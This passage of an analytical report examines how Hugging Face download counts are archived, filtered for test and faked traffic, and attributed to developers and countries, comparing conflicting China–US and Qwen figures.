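4. **Store more than the downloads.** Suggested fields in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* include the repository name, both totals, likes, the date of the last change and an identifier for the current version of the files. The licence, access conditions, model description and declared base model belong there too. Longpre and colleagues had to read these from current pages, and warn that they may not match the state of a model when people downloaded it. The platform's internal identifier for the repository should help to follow a model through a change of name.

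5. **Add new files and never overwrite old ones.** Hugging Face does this with its monthly figures on coding agents. Hugging Face's *agent usage* adds each month as a separate file, so a query for past months returns the same answer next year. The release dataset of Longpre and colleagues changes from day to day, and anyone who cites it should give the version identifier as well as the date.

6. **Save the counting rules.** The archive should include dated copies of Hugging Face's documentation and of the public code that sets the query files for each library. Without them, a later reader could not tell a jump in use from a change of rule.

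The all-time totals can fall, as some did in June 2026. A reply in the forum thread proposes a way to handle this. If today's total is at least as high as yesterday's, the difference is an estimate of the day's downloads. If it is lower, the analyst leaves the estimate blank and records the fall as a revision. Replacing the negative number with zero would hide the revision from later users of the data.

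This treatment misses revisions that are smaller than the day's downloads. Suppose people download a model 400,000 times on a day when Hugging Face removes 300,000 old downloads from its total. The total rises by 100,000, and the archive records an ordinary day. The 30-day counter offers a second check. Writing C(t) for that counter and A(t) for the all-time total, the two should satisfy

C(t) = A(t) − A(t−30).

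If the right-hand side is smaller, Hugging Face has probably removed older downloads from the all-time total, or one counter has updated later than the other. For a model less than 30 days old, the two counters should be equal. In the Model Atlas snapshot, for example, both counters show 169,234 downloads for Qwen's QwQ-32B, which was released that month. The check doesn't detect a correction that removes the same recent downloads from both counters.

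Other people will need a reason to trust the archive. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one digit in the file changes the hash. The Hub displays a hash for the *hub-stats* table, so anyone who noted it at the time can later confirm that a copy is unaltered. A developer disputing a figure could object that the archive's owner altered the file before calculating the hash, so the owner should send each day's hash to an outside party that same day. Even then, the hash can't show that the collector recorded the right numbers. To check that, two organisations could each run a collector and compare results. One of them should keep its copies somewhere other than Hugging Face.

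### Models that disappear

Download histories reconstructed afterwards have a survivorship bias that no counting rule can correct. Longpre and colleagues began with a list of models that were public when they collected the data, then looked up each model's past downloads. A model that its owner had deleted, renamed or made private by then is missing from the entire history, including the weeks when people were downloading it.

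Reconstructing past downloads from the models that remain distorts trends as well as totals, because older models have had more time to disappear. Suppose downloads doubled from 100 million in 2022 to 200 million in 2025. If the models that have since disappeared accounted for 20 per cent of the 2022 downloads and 2 per cent of the 2025 downloads, the reconstruction shows 80 million and 196 million, and downloads appear to have grown by a factor of 2.45 instead of 2. Nobody has published the real percentages for the Hub.

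The error may be tolerable in general research on market shares, but it is worse for safety work because developers and hosts have good reason to withdraw models that turn out to be dangerous. If the developer of the model that writes insecure code deletes its repository on the day of the discovery, an agency that queries the API a month later gets no download count, and a history reconstructed after the deletion omits the model. An agency with a daily archive still has the last recorded total, the growth over the preceding months and the names of the derivatives that declared the model as their base.

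When a model drops out of the daily list, the collector can request its repository directly to rule out a page that failed to load or a change of name. If neither explains the absence, the collector should keep its row in the archive, mark it as unavailable, and record the date the model disappeared.

Older snapshots allow a partial estimate of what the main dataset lacks. An analyst could take every model in the Model Atlas snapshot of 11 March 2025, check which ones the Hub no longer lists, and add up their all-time downloads. As far as the published sources show, nobody has done this. The estimate would still leave out models removed before that date, and even a daily archive misses models uploaded and removed between snapshots.

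The paper's data also lack models with fewer than 200 downloads, which Longpre and colleagues dropped. This removed more than a million of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4 per cent of downloads, so it hardly affects market shares. However, a model built for a harmful purpose may need only a few dozen users to matter, so an agency looking for one should keep these models in its data.

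## Filtering out automated and manipulated downloads

Rankings by raw download count favour old, small models. In Friedman's snapshot of July 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that prepares sentences for searching, had 9.1 per cent of downloads among the top 3,000 models. The AI Wire reports that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. It also reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters (learned numbers), compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads.

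Automated tests account for some downloads, so anyone studying current adoption has to decide which ones to leave out. Researchers mainly do this by setting a minimum number of downloads, flagging unusual days, and limiting a model's age. Each filter also removes some real use.

### Why a test model looks popular

vLLM's tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters that Meta released in 2022. It loads quickly, which makes it convenient for testing, but few people use it for anything else today.

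*Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes into the main code in June 2026, or 64 a day. If each change triggered tests on ten fresh machines, and each machine loaded OPT-125M from the Hub, the tests would add 64 × 10 × 30 = 19,200 downloads a month, all of them automated. The real number could be much higher or lower, depending on how many tests load the model and whether the machines keep saved copies. These downloads would rise and fall with the pace of work on vLLM and reveal almost nothing about demand for OPT-125M.

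Automated downloads also inflate the counts of older models. Programmers seldom change a model's name after writing it into a test or default setting, so software from 2022 still requests models from 2022.

### A minimum number of downloads

Longpre and colleagues exclude models with fewer than 200 downloads because they assume that these models have few users beyond the developer and that many of their other downloads may come from automatic processes. The rule keeps 851,000 models and 97.6 per cent of downloads. The excluded models averaged about 50 downloads each.

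The 200-download minimum does little to filter out automated downloads. Even if the platform counts each user only once a day, a single test system that loads a model daily will pass 200 downloads in less than seven months. OPT-125M is far above that minimum.

The minimum of 200 downloads also disadvantages new models. A model released in the last week of the study had seven days to reach it, while one from 2021 had four years. A weekly minimum would treat old and new models more equally. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of software packages with deceptively similar names, set its lowest threshold at 350 downloads a week, because a package with fewer may never have had a human user. That threshold alone removed about 93.9 per cent of the packages on npm.

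### A rule for unusual days

Some automated traffic arrives in bursts. Interconnects reports that Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the most-downloaded models of all time, has outliers of more than 10 million downloads. To catch such bursts, Lambert and Brand flag any day whose downloads exceed the 75th percentile by more than 2.5 times the interquartile range.

The three invented series below each cover nine days. When each series is sorted from lowest to highest, the third value is the 25th percentile and the seventh is the 75th.

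| | Test fault lasting one day | Test fault lasting three days | Launch of a popular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily downloads | 90, 110, 100, 130, 5,000, 120, 95, 115, 105 | 90, 110, 100, 5,130, 5,000, 5,120, 95, 115, 105 | 9,000, 6,000, 1,200, 1,000, 900, 800, 800, 700, 600 |
| 25th percentile | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| 75th percentile | 120 | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Interquartile range | 20 | 4,900 | 400 |
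| Limit | 120 + 2.5 × 20 = 170 | 5,000 + 2.5 × 4,900 = 17,250 | 1,200 + 2.5 × 400 = 2,200 |
| Days flagged | The day with 5,000 | None | The days with 9,000 and 6,000 |

The rule easily catches the one-day fault. When the fault lasts three days, the inflated values reach the 75th percentile and raise the limit to 17,250, so the rule flags nothing. It generally fails once more than about a quarter of the days are inflated. It never flags downloads from tests that run every day, like vLLM's.

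The rule has the opposite problem with the launch. It flags 15,000 of the 21,000 downloads, though people made all of them, because interest was greatest in the first two days. Deleting those days would leave 6,000 downloads, while capping them at the limit would leave 10,400. In describing their method, Lambert and Brand don't specify which they did. The choice matters most for models whose downloads spike at release, which are often the ones journalists and governments ask about.

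Lambert and Brand have used unfiltered data since August 2025. In that data, a burst of 10 million downloads would make up about 6.5 per cent of Qwen's total in a month like February 2026, when it had 153.6 million.

### A limit on age

OPT-125M passes both filters if its test traffic is steady, but the rolling window filter excludes it because it is more than a year old. Longpre and colleagues argue that after the first year, downloads by software that loads a model without making meaningful use of it start to dominate the count. They add that better or more efficient versions of a model typically appear well within a year.

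Including old models can change which developer ranks first. Interconnects counts only language models released after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This is one reason its figures differ from those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The Center included GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Interconnects gives that as the reason OpenAI ranked first in the Center's figures.

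In the revised version of their paper, Longpre and colleagues test how much their results depend on the one-year limit by repeating the main charts with a six-month limit and with no limit.

| Finding | Six months | One year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration falls after the early years | Yes, more sharply | Yes | Yes, according to the text |
| Concentration rises again in 2025 | Yes, more sharply | Yes | Yes in the text, but the chart's caption confirms it only for the other two |
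| Older models stay prominent in later years | No | No | Yes, especially BERT, CLIP and search models |

The fall and later rise in concentration therefore doesn't depend on setting the limit at exactly one year. The pattern is less certain with no limit, where the paper's own descriptions differ slightly. The test also doesn't show whether China's lead over the United States would hold, because that lead is only 1.3 percentage points in the main results and the test's charts don't give national percentages. Removing the limit would probably help the United States by including older models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text. China's lead is therefore best read as a finding about new models.

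The window also includes some old models under new dates. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, came out in 2022, but a repository with that name ranks second in the paper's list of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4 per cent of downloads. An "archive" copy has another 1.1 per cent. Somebody must have uploaded the old model again, and it counted as recent because the repository was new. The same happens whenever a repackager converts an old model.

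The filter also removes models abruptly. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so from late January 2026 the filter excludes all its downloads, however many people still use it. A sudden drop in a developer's share may only mean that its most popular model is now more than a year old.

### Old models in production

The more serious objection is that the window discards real use of older models. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 dates from 2021, so none of its 255.4 million monthly downloads would count. Some of that traffic surely comes from tests. But a company that uses the model to search its documents has a strong reason to keep it, because changing models means processing every document again. The search compares numbers computed from the user's question with numbers computed earlier from each document, and both sets must come from the same model.

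Each time that company starts its service on a new machine, the service may download the model from the Hub. The download is automated and the model is years old, but customers depend on it. Longpre and colleagues do not estimate how much of the traffic to older models serves no real use. An analysis of the 50 most-downloaded accounts on Hugging Face assumes instead that people really use the heavily downloaded models. It found that 92.48 per cent of downloads went to models with fewer than a billion parameters.

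Neither assumption holds for every model, so whether to use the window should depend on the question being asked. The window is a sensible filter for studying which new models developers are adopting. A security agency that wants to know which models companies already depend on should not use it, because a flaw in a five-year-old search model could affect more systems than a flaw in this month's most popular release. Hugging Face could reduce the need for this choice by marking test traffic, as PyPI does in its public records.

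### Downloads faked on purpose

Test systems inflate download counts by accident, but some people inflate them deliberately. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) warns that users may download a model repeatedly to improve its figures. In the best-documented cases, malware authors inflate the counts to make a new upload look trustworthy.

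The clearest case on the Hub dates from May 2026. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a real OpenAI release and told users to run a program that stole passwords. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, the repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits.

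This is nearly four downloads a second. Hugging Face counts even a request for a description of the query file as a download, so a script could produce that number without downloading any large files. The total also includes downloads by real victims, which nobody outside Hugging Face can separate from automated ones.

*Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* (McCarty, 2025) describes an earlier, larger case on npm. A malicious package called express-exp showed 451,019 downloads on its first day and 4,531,209 in the following week. Its publisher had released nine other packages containing the same malware, the most popular of which had 142 downloads in a week. McCarty suspects that the publisher sent requests through residential proxies, which pass traffic through many household connections, but has not confirmed it.

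Another attacker inflated a package's download count by publishing many versions, since mirrors and security scanners automatically download each new version of an npm package. The attacker published 428 harmless versions of the package ambar-src in two hours, waited three days, and then added malware. By then the package had more than 30,000 downloads. The final total was around 50,000 over 724 versions.

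In February, Tenable's *New Malicious npm Package "ambar-src" Targets Developers with Open Source Malware* (2026) presented the package's 50,000 downloads as a sign of how fast such threats spread. By May, Tenable's *Download pumping* attributed them to automated systems. The security company had published test packages that nobody was using and recorded between 136 and 158 downloads for each new version. ambar-src averaged only about 69 per version, so automated systems alone could account for all of its downloads.

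Tenable also tried the simplest method, requesting the same file repeatedly. An ordinary office laptop added 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour.

### Whether fake downloads attract real users

Fake downloads are also easy to add on PyPI. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) describes a June 2023 experiment in which a script downloaded 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times each. These counted as human downloads because the standard filter removes only requests from known bots.

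Shen and Sood then compared these packages with 19,102 others. Three months later, the extra downloads had not detectably increased real ones. In a parallel experiment, the researchers added stars, GitHub's version of likes, to the pages of 100 new packages, buying some of the stars. This had no detectable effect on downloads either.

The result suggests that programmers aren't easily swayed by a slightly higher download count, perhaps because a bad choice of package wastes their time later. But 100 downloads is very few compared with the 244,000 on the Hub, and Shen and Sood say they can't rule out an effect from larger or longer campaigns. Their packages also didn't reach the top of a trending list, where many more people would have seen them. Even if fake downloads don't persuade any programmers, they make download counts less accurate as data.

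### How to spot faked counts

No single sign proves that somebody faked a count, since most of them also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Who can see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads jump, but likes and derivatives don't | Anyone with a daily archive | A company has added the model to its tests |
| Totals are almost identical every day | Anyone with a daily archive | A program runs on a schedule |
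| One upload is far ahead of similar ones from the same account | Anyone | A popular website linked to it |
| Likes come from accounts with similar names | Anyone | A class or company signed up together |
| Most requests come from a few addresses or accounts | The platform | Many colleagues share one connection |
| Programs request the query file but never the weights | The platform | Programs are checking for updates |

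Daily totals that barely change are a rough sign of automated downloads. If about 5,000 people a day download a model independently of one another, the total should typically vary by around 70 (the square root of 5,000), even if interest stays the same. Weekends usually add a larger swing. If a model records between 4,998 and 5,002 downloads every day for a month, a machine is almost certainly producing them.

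Hugging Face can see stronger signs of faked downloads than the public can, but the only outsider who can buy the request log is the repository's publisher, who in these cases would be the person faking the downloads. A journalist or regulator who suspects manipulation has to ask Hugging Face to check for it.

People who fake downloads can also learn to avoid these signs. A script can vary its daily total, and sending requests through household connections hides that they all come from one person. On the Hub, the malware's author, or somebody helping, seems to have supplied fake likes too. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) rates likes and similar measures as harder to fake than downloads because each requires a separate account. They can still be cheap to buy, though, and the paper cites a price of 0.08 euros for a GitHub star from an account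 that the site will probably delete within a month, and 0.80 euros for one from a more convincing account. At those prices, 667 stars would cost between about 53 and 534 euros.

Spam can also distort derivative counts. Lambert and Brand found that an outlier in their counts for June 2024 was mostly spam, even after they had filtered out models with hardly any downloads. Swierzy and colleagues consider a long history the hardest thing to fake, and recommend looking for measures that contradict each other. Both checks need records from before anyone became suspicious, which is another reason to keep a daily archive.

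### What happens when a count earns a reward

People have more reason to fake a number when something valuable depends on it. A project called tea set out to reward open-source developers according to how many other packages depended on theirs. Swierzy and colleagues later identified 71,710 spam packages on npm, about 2 per cent of the registry, which existed mainly to raise other packages' scores by depending on them. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found no mistakes.

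The spam also corrupted data that researchers use for unrelated purposes. Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were part of the scheme. None of those 532 ranked in the top 1,000 when the count also included indirect dependents, which rely on a package through other packages. At least in this case, the measure that covered more of the network was harder to distort.

At present, a high count on the Hub mainly brings visibility. If a government used the count to award subsidies or contracts, developers would have a financial reason to raise it. If counts above a threshold brought legal duties, developers would have a reason to stay below it, for example by spreading a model over several repositories or moving users to another platform. A competitor could also push a rival over the threshold, because anyone can download a public model, and proof that the downloads were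 fake would not show who was responsible.

Hugging Face could make this kind of inflation harder by publishing the count that includes each user only once a day. The malware collected its downloads within 18 hours, which span at most two dates, so reaching 244,000 under that rule would have taken at least 122,000 separate accounts or internet addresses. Swierzy and colleagues suggest a similar daily limit per address for npm and expect it to put little burden on the registry. The limit would stop someone from inflating downloads with a laptop in an office, but not someone using residential proxies.

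### Coding agents

Automated requests used to come mostly from fixed scripts. They now also come from coding agents, which choose and download models while carrying out a person's instructions. Hugging Face's download software began labelling agents' requests in April 2026, and Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of the labelled traffic.

| Share of labelled requests, 2026 | April | May | June |
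|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 67.8% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 10.4% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| Agents without a registered name | 4.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% |

Claude Code's apparent loss of nine-tenths of its users in May was not real. Hugging Face advises against comparisons with April, when different agents were still adopting the label. The May figures also look doubtful, because between May and June the share of unregistered agents fell by 22 percentage points while Claude Code's rose by 17.5. Some of Claude Code's requests may therefore have carried an unregistered name in May.

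The dataset contains no totals, but Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026) gives some for the first two months. Claude Code made 48.6 million requests for 39,500 users, and Codex made 36.4 million for 34,800, so both averaged more than a thousand requests per user. Agents also tend to repeat a command when it times out, which may add requests.

These figures include searches and uploads, so only some of the requests can have counted as downloads. Even if all of them had, the two agents would have added about 42 million downloads a month, or 1.5 per cent of the 2.81 billion in Friedman's sample. This estimate excludes agents that contact the Hub without Hugging Face's Python software. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has written that "most of our usage is now coming from agents", but he did not specify whether usage includes downloads.

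Agents make it harder to decide what to filter. A test that loads OPT-125M has no user who cares about that model, whereas an agent that downloads a model to build somebody's website is acting for a real person. Removing all automated traffic would exclude both kinds of download. The label could help separate them, but each program sets its own, so someone faking downloads could use it too.

Fake downloads may also influence agents more than they influence people. Shen and Sood point out that agents can select and install software with little human oversight, and suggest testing whether popularity figures sway them. The help text for Hugging Face's command-line tool, which the company has redesigned for agents, includes an example that lists the ten most downloaded models. If fake downloads had put a model at the top of that list, an agent that followed the example and picked that model would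 add a real download.

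## Assigning downloads to base models, developers and countries

After filtering the downloads, an analyst has to decide whom to credit with the rest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it made by training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on the output of its own R1 model. Lambert and Brand report 4.6 million downloads of it by late May 2026. Those downloads count for DeepSeek and China if the analyst credits the uploader, but for Meta and the United States if the analyst credits the maker of the base model.

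### Uploader or base model

Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use each in different charts. Crediting the uploader suits questions about who controls the files that people download. A host that finds password-stealing code in a converted model needs to know which account uploaded it, and the original developer may have had nothing to do with it. Crediting the base model suits questions about dependence. If Meta stopped releasing Llama models, people who use converted copies would lose future versions, as would people who download directly from Meta.

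Either rule can give credit out of proportion to what a developer contributed. Many people presumably chose DeepSeek's version of Llama for the reasoning skills DeepSeek added, yet the base-model rule gives DeepSeek no credit for those downloads. The uploader rule gives an account that only compressed a model the same credit per download as a company that spent millions training one.

### Recursive attribution step by step

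A derivative can itself have derivatives, so finding the base model may take several steps. The method that Longpre and colleagues call recursive attribution uses a family tree in which each model points to the models it came from. A model counts as a derivative only if it started from another model's weights. Sharing an architecture or code isn't enough. For each download, the method works as follows:

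1. Look up the parents listed for the downloaded model. If there are none, credit its uploader.
2. If there are several, take the first one in the model's description or in the annotator's record.
3. If that parent is missing from the snapshot of public models, credit the uploader of the downloaded model.
4. Otherwise, move to the parent and look up its parents in turn.
5. On reaching a model with no known parent, called the root, credit the download to the root's author and that author's country.

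The invented family below has four models and a million downloads. Heron-Mix is a merge, a model that combines the weights of two others. One of those two is Finch, a base model from outside the family that was developed by an American company.

| Model | Uploader | Listed parents | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Chinese company | None | 200,000 |
| Heron-Law | American company | Heron | 100,000 |
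| Heron-Law-GGUF | Online repackager | Heron-Law | 500,000 |
| Heron-Mix | Individual user | Heron-Law, then Finch | 200,000 |

Heron has no parent, so its downloads stay with the Chinese company. Heron-Law leads directly to Heron, and Heron-Law-GGUF leads to Heron through Heron-Law. Heron-Mix has two parents, but the method follows only the first, which also leads to Heron. So the Chinese company is credited with all one million downloads, five times as many as under the uploader rule.

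| Credit goes to | Uploader rule | Recursive attribution | Recursive, if Heron-Mix lists Finch first | Recursive, if Heron-Law is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 100% | 80% | 22.2% |
| United States | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Online groups | 50% | 0% | 0% | 55.6% |
| Individual users | 20% | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |

Swapping two names in one model's description moves 20 per cent of the downloads from China to the United States. An analyst could avoid this by splitting a merged model's downloads equally between its parent models, which would give China 90 per cent and the United States 10 per cent. An agency tracing a flaw should follow every parent, because a merged model can inherit the flaw from any of them.

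A missing model has a much larger effect. If the American company deletes Heron-Law before the researchers take their snapshot, its 100,000 downloads disappear from the data. The two models that list it as their first parent also lose their connection to Heron, so their downloads are assigned to their uploaders instead. China's share falls from 100 to 22.2 per cent, although people downloaded the same files.

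The published description leaves unclear where Heron-Law-GGUF's downloads would go if Heron had disappeared instead. They could go to the American company, as the last known ancestor, or stay with the repackager. Anyone reusing the method should state which they chose. Such long chains are fairly uncommon among popular models, however. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated by hand, about 7 per cent of downloads went to models two or more rounds of adaptation away from a base model.

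### How recursion changes the published charts

The paper's ranking of countries and developers for the latest year appears to use the uploader rule, since it lists repackagers under their own names. Its charts of shares over time use recursive attribution, which can give very different results. Germany has only 0.4 per cent of recent downloads in the ranking, but it appears in the time chart's caption as a prominent contributor alongside China and individual users. This is probably because so many image adapters descend from German models. CompVis, a research group in Munich, published the first version of Stable Diffusion, and the FLUX image generators come from a company in Freiburg.

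The time chart also shows that the recursion was incomplete, because the repackager lmstudio-community still appears among the leading developers. If every conversion had a usable link to its parent model, nearly all of that account's downloads would have counted toward the original developers.

The reason may be that Longpre and colleagues list the family tree as covering only their annotated sample, which has about half of all downloads. For the rest, they may have used the parents named in model descriptions or assigned the downloads to the uploader. The time charts are therefore best read as a mixture of the two rules.

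### The repackagers' share

Under the uploader rule, lmstudio-community had 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, comfy had 5.4 per cent and mlx-community had 2.6 per cent. Together they had 24.4 per cent, slightly more than the "over 22%" in the paper's text. lmstudio-community alone had more downloads than all the organisations the paper assigns to the United States, which together had 15.8 per cent.

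China leads the United States by only 1.3 percentage points in the same ranking, so its lead could depend on which models lmstudio-community had converted. Assuming all of lmstudio-community's downloads were of Chinese or American models, crediting the original developers would put the United States ahead if American models made up more than about 54 per cent of those downloads, and would widen China's lead if Chinese models made up most of them. The ranking doesn't show the split.

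Repackagers also affect counts of derivatives, because people build on their copies. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's August 2026 report ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth publishes compressed versions of other developers' models and copies prepared for further training, and many of the derivatives built on them extend the Qwen family. A ranking that traced each derivative to its original base model would credit those to Qwen and leave Unsloth with far fewer.

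### Parent tags that uploaders write themselves

The usual evidence of a model's parent on the Hub is the base_model tag, which the uploader fills in. Lambert and Brand use this tag to count derivatives, including only those that have more than five downloads and a declared parent on their list of leading models.

An uploader can forget the tag, misspell the parent's name or leave it out on purpose, as a company might to present a lightly altered model as its own work. Others may name a famous parent to attract attention. Longpre and colleagues found that the Hub's data often lacked such details, so they paid annotators to check descriptions, papers and code. An expert reviewed about a tenth of the annotators' labels and found every type at least 90 per cent accurate.

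The choice of evidence can nearly double a count. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 models that mentioned Qwen anywhere in their tags. The larger number probably includes both models that only share Qwen's architecture and real derivatives whose uploaders never filled in the parent field. The true number could be between the two, or higher than both if many uploaders don't mention Qwen at all.

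Comparing weights could supply some of the missing links, since the weights of a compressed or lightly trained copy still resemble its parent's. That would require downloading and analysing the files, which is much more work than reading tags, so it would be most worthwhile for popular models with no declared parent.

### How a download gets a country

Longpre and colleagues looked up each organisation's website from its Hugging Face page and assigned the organisation to the country of its headquarters. They labelled organisations without a single national base as "Online" or "International". To protect individual users' privacy, they did not assign them to any country.

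Individual users are the largest group in the ranking, with 33.8 per cent of recent downloads, about twice China's share. Online and international organisations had another 23.8 per cent. About two-thirds of that must belong to lmstudio-community, because its share is too large to fit under any country. This leaves 42.4 per cent for all countries combined.

Some national shares may depend on a single account. The United Kingdom has 3.6 per cent of recent downloads, the same share as the account stable-diffusion. India has 3.4 per cent, the same as strangerzonehf, which publishes image adapters. The matching figures suggest that these accounts belong to those countries. If so, either country would lose nearly all of its share if its account moved abroad.

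Headquarters are also a rough guide to where people do the work, because a company may have its head office in one country and its researchers in several others. Lambert and Brand also classify developers by headquarters. They place AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States, and Hugging Face, whose head office is in New York, under Europe. Another analyst could reasonably classify them differently, but both are small enough in Lambert and Brand's data to make little difference.

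Country shares also reflect where a model's supplier is based, which may not be where its users are. A Chinese share of 17.1 per cent means that models uploaded by Chinese organisations received 17.1 per cent of downloads, wherever the downloaders were. Hugging Face can see roughly where requests come from and reports that people typically use models most in the region that produced them, but outsiders can't check this.

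### Four comparisons of China and the United States

Four comparisons of Chinese and American downloads circulate widely, and China leads in all of them. Longpre and colleagues give China 17.1 per cent of downloads and the United States 15.8 per cent. The Decoder published a table giving China 44.2 per cent and the United States 27.9 per cent, most likely from the public dashboard that accompanies Longpre and colleagues' paper. Hugging Face reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads over the past year. *China is winning the open source AI race*, daily.dev's summary of that report, gives the American share as 36.5 per cent and the period as February 2025 to February 2026. Lambert and Brand report totals of 1.15 billion Chinese downloads and 723 million American ones by March 2026.

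| Source | Models | Period | Counting and filters | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All types with at least 200 downloads, created August 2024 to August 2025 | August 2024 to August 2025 | One download per user per day | Apparently the uploader |
| The Decoder | Popular new models of all types | 2025 | Probably public counts, first year after creation only | Not stated |
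| Hugging Face | Not stated | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models released since ChatGPT | November 2023 to March 2026 | Public counts, with some unusual days removed before July 2025 | The organisation that released the model |

All the sources that state a rule for assigning downloads to countries use the organisation's headquarters. Their shares still aren't directly comparable because they are calculated from different totals. The paper's total includes downloads that belong to no country, while Lambert and Brand's regional totals cover only organisations with a country. Leaving out individuals and online groups makes the figures more comparable. In the paper, for example, China's share becomes 17.1 ÷ 42.4, or 40 per cent.

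| Source | China, as a share of downloads with a country | United States, on the same basis | Chinese downloads for each American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 40% | 37% | 1.08 |
| Hugging Face | 41%, if it left out the rest | 36.5%, if it left out the rest | 1.12 |
| The Decoder | 56% | 35% | 1.58 |
| Lambert and Brand | 56% | 35% | 1.59 |

The paper's 17.1 per cent and Hugging Face's 41 per cent may therefore describe nearly the same situation, although they look contradictory. Hugging Face doesn't explain how it calculated its figure, but the same report says that individuals and groups without a clear location account for about half of all-time downloads. If they had a similar share last year, China and the United States couldn't together have had 77.5 per cent of the total. In that case, Hugging Face must have left those downloads out or credited many of them to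 the makers of the base models.

The close match between The Decoder's table and Lambert and Brand's totals is partly a coincidence, since the table covers a single year and the totals cover more than two. In March 2025, their totals were 97 million for China and 177 million for the United States. Subtracting these from the later totals leaves 1,053 million Chinese downloads and 546 million American ones over the following year, or 1.93 Chinese downloads for each American one. Hugging Face's ratio for almost the same twelve months is 1.12, so the period covered can't explain the difference between the two ratios.

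The choice of models is a more likely cause. Lambert and Brand include only recent language models, where Qwen is very strong. They leave out older search and image models, many of them American, that are still heavily downloaded. If Hugging Face included those models, its figures would give the United States a larger share. Repeated requests may also widen the gap, because Lambert and Brand count them and Hugging Face may not have.

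Start dates also matter. The paper's ranking covers models created from August 2024, so it excludes Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, but includes Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released that September. Under the first-year rule behind The Decoder's table, downloads of Llama 3.1 count until July 2025. That should have helped the United States, yet China's lead is much larger in that table. Repeated requests, a different attribution rule or strong Chinese growth in late 2025 must have more than offset this.

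Even figures for a single family of models can conflict. Using the dashboard, AI World reported more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand give only 476 million for all Llama models from November 2023 to March 2026. The difference may be largely because they removed unusual days, which affected their figures for the first half of 2025.

The evidence that China leads the United States in downloads of recent models is therefore strong, but the size of the lead is uncertain. Writers describing the leading language models can use Lambert and Brand's figures and say so. For the Hub as a whole, the paper's smaller estimate of the gap is safer because it excludes repeated requests, though crediting lmstudio-community's conversions to their original developers could still reverse the gap.

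### Three figures for Qwen

Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, wrongly attributed Alibaba's claim of 3 billion Qwen downloads to Hugging Face's August 2026 report. The number came from a statement that Alibaba had emailed to journalists, as TNW pointed out.

| Source of figure | Downloads | Period | Average per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
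| Alibaba | More than 3,000 million | Six months to August 2026 | 500 million | All platforms |
| Hugging Face | 2,045 million | January to July 2026 | 292 million | The Hub |
| Lambert and Brand | 153.6 million | February 2026 | 153.6 million | Qwen language models on their list, on the Hub |

Alibaba's total covers six months and Hugging Face's covers seven, so the real gap is wider than the difference between the totals. At Hugging Face's average rate, six months on the Hub would yield about 1.75 billion downloads, and the remaining 1.25 billion in Alibaba's total would have to come from other platforms. That is possible, since Alibaba also distributes Qwen through ModelScope and its cloud business, but it hasn't published the breakdown needed to check this.

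The period covered by the 3 billion downloads is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that they had accumulated over the past six months, while eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) called them cumulative and gave no period. An all-time total of 3 billion would be much easier to reconcile with the Hub's figures.

Lambert and Brand's figure for February is about half of Hugging Face's monthly average. Growth explains some of the difference, since Qwen's downloads had already risen from 87.5 million in December. But if January was like February, the remaining five months would have needed to average nearly 348 million to reach Hugging Face's total of 2,045 million. Scope probably explains some of the difference too. Hugging Face's figure covers almost every Qwen repository, since including all of them raises it only to 2,061 million, while Lambert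 and Brand leave out Qwen's search models and image generators.

The attribution rule also affects Qwen's total. These Hub figures appear to cover only Qwen's own repositories, so they omit downloads of converted copies from lmstudio-community or Unsloth. Recursive attribution would raise the total, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has published the resulting figure for 2026.

### What South Korean developers build on

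Governments often want to know how much developers in their own country depend on foreign models. In one study, the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea tallied the base models that South Korean developers had used for the models they published. Download shares can't be used to measure this dependence because they cover users everywhere.

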